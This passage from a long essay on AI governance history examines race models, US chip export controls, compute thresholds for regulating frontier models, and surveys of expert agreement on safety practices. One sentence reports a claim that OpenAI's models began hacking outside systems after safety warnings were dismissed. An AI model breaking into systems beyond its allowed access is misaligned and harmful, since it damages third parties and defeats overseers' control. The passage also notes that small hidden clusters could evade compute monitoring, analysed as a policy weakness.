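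Two papers from 2025 show how much the conclusions can differ. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think. The disagreement is about how bad it would be to come second and how opponents would react, which algebra cannot settle.

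Direct tests have only just begun. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

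The preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and less likely if they were ahead. The result for the opponent's choice was strong, but the result for being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

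Leaders in the experiment grew more careful, which fits the formula Δ/*e*, and players copied their opponents' unsafe choices, which looks like the start of a race to the bottom. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model ruins everyone. A laboratory experiment cannot reproduce that shared risk.

### The harm that race talk can do

In November 2017, two months after Flynn's post, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that talk of a race carried risks separate from those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners. The models give a reason to take this warning seriously, because a company that believes its rival will cut corners has less incentive to be careful, whether or not the belief is true. In the example with payoffs of 10, 8, 2 and 0,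 a rumour that lowers *p* from 60% to 40% is enough to make two careful companies careless.

The same objection applies to the models, since a politician may remember the word "race" but not the formula. Askell and colleagues warned that assuming companies care only about profit can be self-fulfilling, but they made that assumption because it was the worst case. Still, I doubt that academic models did much to spread the idea of a race.

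Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted the idea of an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen cited this race to argue against safety regulation, writing that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance.

### What companies and governments did

Flynn already considered "avoid an arms race" a safe recommendation in 2017, so the models were not needed to establish it. They could still have affected how companies and governments tried to follow it.

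OpenAI's charter of April 2018 comes closest to the 2013 model. The company worried about a late-stage race that would leave no time for precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing and start helping. In the model, that would remove a competitor and lower enmity. But the charter cites no research, and the idea of joining forces is simple enough that people could think of it without a formal model. A firmer connection is that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote about cooperation.

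By 2026 the main commitment was much weaker. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but leaves the companies to police themselves, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it and called it only a start.

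The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The accord's audits could lower the risk in other ways, but not by enough. Even if every company spent a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, while the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". Basu adds that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that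 its technology might threaten humanity's existence. These companies understood the danger and kept competing, as the models predict.

Governments moved further from Flynn's recommendation. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build general AI first. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the plan as removing regulations to encourage innovation, though the plan also prioritises evaluating AI systems and researching how they work.

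After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen that November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two agreements deal with accidents and weapons, and do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

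Flynn's diagnosis fits this case poorly. Researchers had a clear question by 2013 and a widely shared direction by 2017, but the policy did not follow. The people who could have slowed the race had strong reasons not to, and another conceptual model would not have removed those reasons. Companies and governments also went ahead without waiting for the research.

Flynn's diagnosis fits better where a government has to choose a particular measure. Bessent's argument for keeping a lead has some support in the formula Δ/*e* (lead divided by enmity), since a larger lead allows the leader more safety. But steps that hold a rival back, such as limits on chip exports, may also make it more hostile. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to about 0.33. If enmity rises only to 0.6, the safety level rises to 0.5. The policy helps only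 if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity, and only if the leader uses the advantage to improve safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds the possibility that a hostile rival who is somewhat behind will gamble. The models turned a general fear into a question about lead and enmity, but officials still cannot measure either one.

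## Computing power as something to regulate

Officials can measure computing power, or compute, by counting chips, but they have no such direct measure of a country's lead in AI or its hostility. Of the questions that strategy researchers raised in 2017, how to control compute has gone furthest towards actual rules. It is therefore the best test of Flynn's prediction that clearer questions would lead to policy.

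### From a remark to a body of research

In two sentences of an interview with Wiblin, Brundage suggested offering developers computing power in return for safety monitoring. He also gave a reason to think such a bargain might work. He said a fairly small number of organisations had most of the computing power and talent, so an unknown outsider had almost no chance of overtaking them. These organisations could agree to be cautious in the later stages of development and to check one another's safety procedures. Brundage did not say who would withhold computing power from a developer that refused.

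The subject became more definite in 2018. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to point out how much compute mattered for governing AI. In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the amount of computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They did not propose a strategy, but the trend suggested that whoever controlled the chips would have some control over AI progress, if that progress depended on using ever more of them.

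Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), including Flynn, studied the chips themselves. In February 2020 Flynn wrote a brief recommending tighter export controls on semiconductor technology. Two months later he and his colleague Saif Khan published a Brookings paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* lists that paper among its sources. Less than three years after advising most people to wait, Flynn was arguing for a specific and contentious measure. The exceptions he had made in 2017 did not include export controls, which fitted badly with one of those exceptions, avoiding an arms race.

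In "The Semiconductor Supply Chain", CSET (2021) broke the industry into its parts and looked for points where governments could apply controls. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, counted this work and "AI and Compute" among the research he had found most informative.

Lennart Heim of GovAI then worked on data centres, cloud computing and the use of compute to single out powerful models. He and Brundage were two of the main authors of the 2024 paper with Sastry. It described 12 ways to use compute to govern AI, from an international register of chips to a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. Brundage's half-formed idea had become a list of options, although the authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

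### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In 2020, Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, described AI as the product of a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues compared the three as targets for regulation and argued that compute has four advantages.

Computing power is excludable, meaning its owner can keep other people from using it. A chip can serve only one user at a time, and its owner can cut that user off by disconnecting the chip. An algorithm is harder to control because once someone has published it, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

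Compute is also detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. In 2023, only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Compute is easier to quantify than the talent of a research team, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

Finally, a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips. Making them takes more than 1,000 steps spread over many countries, but some steps depend on a single country. According to figures CSET sent to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, Taiwan made 92% of the most advanced logic chips. The Netherlands made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The United States made neither, so it would need its allies' help to control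 them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages have limits. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. Finding that out requires the owner to monitor and report on its customers, which threatens their privacy. Developers might also spread a training run over many smaller sites.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

A regulator can use compute to decide which models deserve attention. The usual estimate for a language model is

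training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

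6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American executive order of 2023 set one of 10<sup>26</sup>. Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times the European threshold but less than two-fifths of the American one. A model of the same size would need to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so a regulator has to add that computation separately.

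An inspector can check a company's figure against its hardware. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Chips | Power, before cooling | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 20,000 | 25 megawatts | 2 weeks | 5 months |
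| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |

A company with 1,000 chips could not plausibly have trained a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it could reach 10<sup>25</sup> in less than a year. Its cluster would be much harder to notice than one large enough for 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Where the chip controls came from

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of chips and chipmaking technology to China. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022), one part of the rule banned anyone from supplying leading-edge graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, to anyone in China. The ban also covered foreign-made chips. Other parts restricted the equipment and software that Chinese factories would need to make such chips themselves. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, the analyst Gregory Allen called the policy a landmark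 in US-China relations. He later told The Wire China that it had limited the chips sold to China to about the state of the art in early 2020.

CSET's researchers had a documented connection to the people who made this policy, because Saif Khan, an author of the CSET studies, held a relevant government post for about 18 months before the rule appeared. Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) recommended that the United States and its allies deny China advanced lithography tools and several other inputs that only they could supply. In April 2021 he joined the National Security Council, where he worked on semiconductor and AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by IFP, a think tank he joined later. In June a White House review of supply chains recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment, as Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports* (2021) describes.

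How much of the rule came from him is much less certain. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, names the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as an architect of the controls. Slesinger, in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, pictures a small, fast team with strong White House backing, but admits to guessing without inside knowledge. Similarity between the rule and CSET's advice doesn't prove much either, because other think tanks gave similar advice. CNAS, for example, urged the government to deepen controls on chipmaking equipment together with allies.

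On chips themselves, the 2022 rule contradicted Khan's paper by denying leading AI chips to every buyer in China. Khan had wanted the United States and its allies to permit most chip sales to China for peaceful commercial uses, but block sales for dangerous purposes such as nuclear weapons design or abusive surveillance. If China kept buying foreign chips, the sellers would keep some power over how it used them.

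This fits Dafoe's view that AI governance research creates most of its value through people. Khan's knowledge of the industry would have been useful to the government even when it rejected his written recommendation.

The strategic direction came largely from elsewhere. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2022 Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Controls on chip technology had already begun in President Trump's first term. Khan's case rested on military and human rights concerns and covered 5G networks, hypersonic weapons and cryptography as well as AI, so an official could accept all of it without having any view about transformative AI.

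### Where the thresholds came from

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, issued on 30 October 2023, came closer to the concerns of AI strategists. It required American developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 of the chips in the table above. No publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations by February 2024, so the main threshold was aimed at future systems.

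One provision of the order can be clearly traced to research. The 2022 controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but left them free to rent the same chips from a cloud provider. In 2023 Heim, Janet Egan and several others proposed requiring providers to identify such customers, and the order included a similar rule for foreign customers who trained very large models. The question arose from an earlier policy and was narrow enough for researchers to answer within about a year.

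In a 2024 letter to the think tank RAND, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for the order and had been particularly involved in the section that contains the thresholds. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, providing initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress the month before. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had shaped it, but RAND's chief executive had acknowledged that RAND helped. Cruz did not identify who chose the figure of 10<sup>26</sup>.

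Buchanan, who had described the triad, was by then a White House adviser on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* presents such appointments as signs of outside influence. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His appointment put a researcher with clear views on compute inside the government, but it does not show that he wrote any particular clause.

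The only evidence linking the European threshold to the American one is their resemblance. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer has extra duties. European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after the American order. They may have borrowed the method, but they set the threshold ten times lower and attached different duties to it.

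In January 2025 the Biden administration used 10<sup>26</sup> again to define "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of worldwide export rules. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office that month, and his administration withdrew the framework in May. But California uses the same figure to define frontier models in SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency.

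On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own executive order on AI, which departed from the approach that Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* (2026) describes as laissez-faire. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) describes the procedure. Developers consult the government on whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

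### Whether the chip controls did good

Researchers agreed far more about how to control chips than about whether doing so would make the world safer. Apart from the trade-off between gaining a lead and creating enmity, the controls might make China more determined to build its own chips.

China responded by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking in 2023. In late 2024 it announced a ban on selling key minerals to the United States and opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). Less than a year after the first rule, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, more advanced than many people had thought China could produce. Some critics concluded that the United States had acted too early and should have kept China reliant on foreign suppliers, much as Khan had recommended. Allen and others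 replied that China had been working towards self-sufficiency in chips long before October 2022.

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the export controls largely a failure from the start. The think tank supports blocking sales to the Chinese military but argues that losing the whole Chinese market harms American companies and national security. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, points to signs that the controls are working and argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

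The hardware gap is large. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But this compares only two sites, and China was behind in chipmaking before the controls. Working out how much the controls contributed would require knowing how large the gap would have been without them. Even then, it would be unclear whether slowing China down makes a catastrophe less likely.

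Flynn had warned that bad policies are hard to reverse, which has been only partly true of the chip controls. The US government tightened them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that by September 2025 they had become secondary to trade negotiations, and many of the specialists who had run them had left. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip that earlier rules had kept out of China. The rules were fairly easy to loosen, but the factories and expertise that China has built in response will remain whatever the US government decides.

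### Powerful models below the threshold

A different weakness of thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and would fall below the European threshold in about 15 months.

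On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied to that post that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

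Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on it had already left one serious incident outside the rules, the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

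Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem, because regulators then have more models to oversee. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise finds that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold, but raising it will miss more of the efficient models. No single threshold can solve both problems, because both arise from compute becoming a less reliable measure of capability.

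Heim and Leonie Koessler had anticipated much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer must do. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. On this view, a low threshold is acceptable as long as crossing it requires little more than a notification from the developer. The filter still misses a dangerous model that falls below it, such as a specialised biological model, which is why the 2023 order had a separate threshold for biology.

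Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, a measure closer to capability that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a month earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means a stronger model. Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their systems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, including that it does not reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning.

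Falling compute needs are a greater problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large data centres. backslashN describes a plan under which companies could safely publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If 10<sup>25</sup> operations are enough for a dangerous model, the table above implies that 1,000 chips would be sufficient. A site with that many chips would draw little more than a megawatt, which makes it easy to hide.

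In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) respond by measuring all the compute a company uses instead of the size of one training run. Each company would log every job on its chips, with its purpose, and disclose the totals. In their example, research to improve capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. This accounting could enforce the kind of common rule that slowed the race in Gan's model. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version, but that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. Their method works for known companies with large fleets of chips, but it would not find the hidden site.

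### What kind of research did the work

Compute followed Flynn's path more closely than any earlier case, but in a different order. The detailed studies came first, between 2018 and 2021, followed by the chip controls in 2022 and the reporting threshold in 2023. Sastry and colleagues did not publish their general account of why and how to govern compute until February 2024, and they cited existing policies as one reason it was needed.

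Most of the useful work was empirical. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the compute behind published systems, while CSET's researchers found out which companies made each tool and which countries could do without them. This work took patience and technical knowledge more than the rare aptitude Flynn had described, and even Flynn contributed to it, though his own attempts at disentanglement had failed. Khan had studied physics and worked in intellectual property law. In China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, he says that policymakers need a deep understanding of both the technology and export regulations to design controls that affect their intended targets without doing wider damage.

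A defender of Flynn could point out that someone first had to recognize compute as the input worth studying, and Brundage, Hwang and Buchanan all helped with that conceptual work. But the idea is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and officials worried about Chinese weapons and telecommunications had separately come to focus on the same chips. Without CSET's figures, they would not have known from the idea alone which machines to control or whose cooperation they needed.

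The entangled question here was whether holding China back would make advanced AI safer. Conceptual research might have helped to resolve it, but the government imposed the controls before anyone had answered it.

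## The search for aims that experts agree on

A charitable funder has to decide what would help before it spends money, whereas a government can restrict chip exports without knowing whether this makes advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy had a particular interest in the strategic direction that Flynn predicted, because it wanted to spend more on AI governance than it could find good uses for. Its staff looked for intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project. If research was clearing the bottleneck, people in the field should have agreed on more of these goals over time.

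### What Open Philanthropy was willing to fund

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and had commented on Flynn's draft, wrote the organisation's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* in 2020. It begins with a success in nuclear non-proliferation. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his co-authors took its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. Under the resulting programme, former Soviet states had got rid of more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

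Nearly everyone in Washington agreed that terrorists should not obtain Soviet warheads, so the senators could go straight to working out how to prevent it. Muehlhauser had no comparable aim for AI. He kept no concrete list of intermediate goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing too much. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might help states with lower safety standards take the lead.

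He used a small calculation to show how sign uncertainty affects a funder. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. A second grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20,

so each unit costs $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but a funder with a strict standard may still reject it. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in AI governance than in technical work on alignment.

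The uncertainty limited what Open Philanthropy supported but did not stop it from spending. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made since 2015 at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. The money went mostly to research, scholarships, career advice and educating officials. He also supported a few specific goals, such as better ways to gain confidence that advanced AI systems will work as intended.

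### Less agreement than before

By July 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. ("Longtermist" describes people who give great weight to the long-run future.) His colleagues also disagreed about more basic questions: whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, whether extending current methods could make a broadly superhuman system share human values, and how AI was most likely to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might be less agreement on such questions than a few years earlier.

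This counts against Flynn's prediction, at least over its first four years. Muehlhauser cited Flynn's post when he discussed research that might clarify the goals, so the two had the same kind of work in mind. Several people had tried it, including Muehlhauser, and he was not sure the field understood its situation much better as a result. He also found it hard to define useful projects for researchers who did not share his longtermist outlook, whereas Flynn had expected disentanglement to produce questions that such people could answer.

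Muehlhauser believed that the disagreement came from a real lack of clarity, and that the problem was worse than in Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics. He acknowledged another possible explanation, that the field simply had more experienced people than before and therefore more opinions. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy could pursue a goal it was confident about even if other experts disagreed. His account is one person's impression of his conversations, but the survey by Clarke and colleagues supports part of it, since its respondents differed widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe.

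Muehlhauser's career advice was close to Flynn's. He recommended building skills and credibility for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the most important decisions about transformative AI. If it came this century, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. But he advised most aspiring strategists to work in a government or a leading AI company first, so that they would understand what those institutions could do. The forum reader with experience of medicine had given Flynn similar advice in 2017.

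### The research that helped

Muehlhauser's 2021 post lists the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative. Nine of the 12 entries concern the progress of AI or its possible effect on economic growth. OpenAI produced five of these and Open Philanthropy the other four. Two more are CSET's studies of the chip industry. The remaining entry is *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson uses economics and other disciplines to imagine a society of copied human minds.

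None of the 12 is a general map of the field. Dafoe's research agenda and Drexler's report on AI services are missing, although both appeared in the right period. This suggests that Muehlhauser learned more from measurements and forecasts than from attempts to sort out the field's questions.

The list has limits as evidence. Its starting date excludes *Superintelligence*, which had given the field much of its vocabulary. Muehlhauser's employer wrote a third of the entries and funded CSET. Some of the forecasting also required conceptual work. Open Philanthropy's draft report on AI timelines broke the question of when transformative AI would arrive into narrower ones, including how much computation it would take to train, how quickly computation would become cheaper and how much a developer would pay. This is disentanglement in Flynn's sense, but it produced quantities that people could estimate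 and dispute. The list is therefore better evidence for combining conceptual work with estimates than for skipping conceptual work.

In 2020 he had made a different list, of work that had probably improved the outcome of transformative AI. It included research on how rivals could cooperate, seminars for congressional staff, newsletters, career guides and the recruitment of junior people. He thought each had probably helped only a little, and he usually had some doubt that it had helped at all. Much of the list covers training and informing people, which fits Dafoe's view of where the field's value lay.

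### Asking more people

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to collect opinions more systematically. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and what their "theory of victory" was, or their overall plan for getting through the development of transformative AI safely.

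Rethink Priorities did not publish the results openly, and readers at first had to request access to a summary. According to a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the folder later became available to anyone with the link, but readers were still asked to follow a policy on sharing its contents. The findings could help funders and newcomers, and two training programmes put the report on their reading lists. The findings were less useful as a public guide for the many people Flynn had told to wait for a direction.

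The findings also went out of date quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT just as the survey period ended. One author later wrote that this and other events had opened several policy windows (periods when governments are unusually ready to adopt new measures), and that readers might notice odd omissions.

Muehlhauser changed his position too. Two years after complaining that he had so few clear goals, he wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) that "much has changed". He now tentatively favoured policies including licences for developing the most advanced models, a register of cutting-edge chips, independent safety tests, compulsory incident reports and an emergency power switch for large data centres. He warned that nobody had examined any of the 12 ideas closely enough, and that they could still do harm. He sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares, so he was proposing rules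 for a company he helped to oversee.

Many of these ideas, especially those about chips, came from research, but Muehlhauser published them because recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for proposals. He partly avoided the dispute over speed by giving priority to measures that would both reduce risk directly and let governments slow AI down later, when he expected the danger to be greatest. Someone could support a register of chips on these grounds without deciding whether AI was advancing too fast in 2023.

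### Agreement on what companies should do

Three weeks later GovAI finished a survey with a very different result. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and 51 answered (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). The respondents rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was positive for all 50. For a typical practice, 85% agreed and fewer than 5% disagreed.

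| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
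| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dafoe among its respondents. So at least some of the people who reached the consensus had taken part in the earlier disputes. But the question had changed. Muehlhauser had asked his colleagues what the world should aim for, while GovAI asked what a company should do if it was going to build AGI anyway.

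Ratings were lower for practices closer to the old disputes. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which is partly a question about how fast AI should advance, drew the most disagreement, from 16% of respondents. Respondents were also less enthusiastic about involving governments. Company employees rated giving a government prior notice at 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics, though with so few respondents this difference was not statistically significant.

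Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had also raised the level of agreement. Experts who agree that companies should audit their models may still disagree about who should choose the auditor or what should happen if a model fails. The researchers considered the abstraction useful because other people could start from a shared practice and work out the details.

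### Why people can share practices but not aims

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* treated direction as coming before policy. But people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, as when several judges support the same ruling for conflicting reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applies the idea to AI policy. It argues that people worried about present harms and people worried about more distant ones can cooperate on urgent shared problems without giving up their separate goals.

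Some invented figures illustrate how this works. Three experts each estimate how much good two policies would do.

| Expert's main fear | Test models before release | Slow down all American developers |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | 8 | 30 |
| Terrorists misuse AI | 6 | 5 |
| China overtakes the United States | 2 | −40 |
| Average | 5.3 | −1.7 |

All three support testing, although each hopes to find something different, so no mixture of these three types would make it look harmful. They disagree on slowing down, so its average depends on who takes part in the survey. Adding a second expert who fears losing control raises the average to about 6, while adding a second expert who fears China instead lowers it to about −11.

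The agreement on testing has limits too. If every failed test delayed a release by a year, testing would slow American developers down, and the third expert might well oppose it.

The choice of respondents could therefore distort a survey about aims more than one about basic precautions. GovAI's researchers acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and that respondents may not have been typical of those invited. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed outside audits, about 50 of the 92 invited experts (54%) would still have supported them. But inviting experts who thought AGI was unrealistic might still have produced different answers.

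A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), drew on a broader group of 76 experts in fields including infrastructure, democracy, biological and nuclear weapons, and discrimination. It found "some expert consensus" on transparency, outside scrutiny and assessing risks in advance. These resemble the most popular practices in GovAI's survey, so the agreement extends beyond people who work on AGI. However, the later survey's conclusion is more cautious than GovAI's.

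### Preparing without a shared forecast

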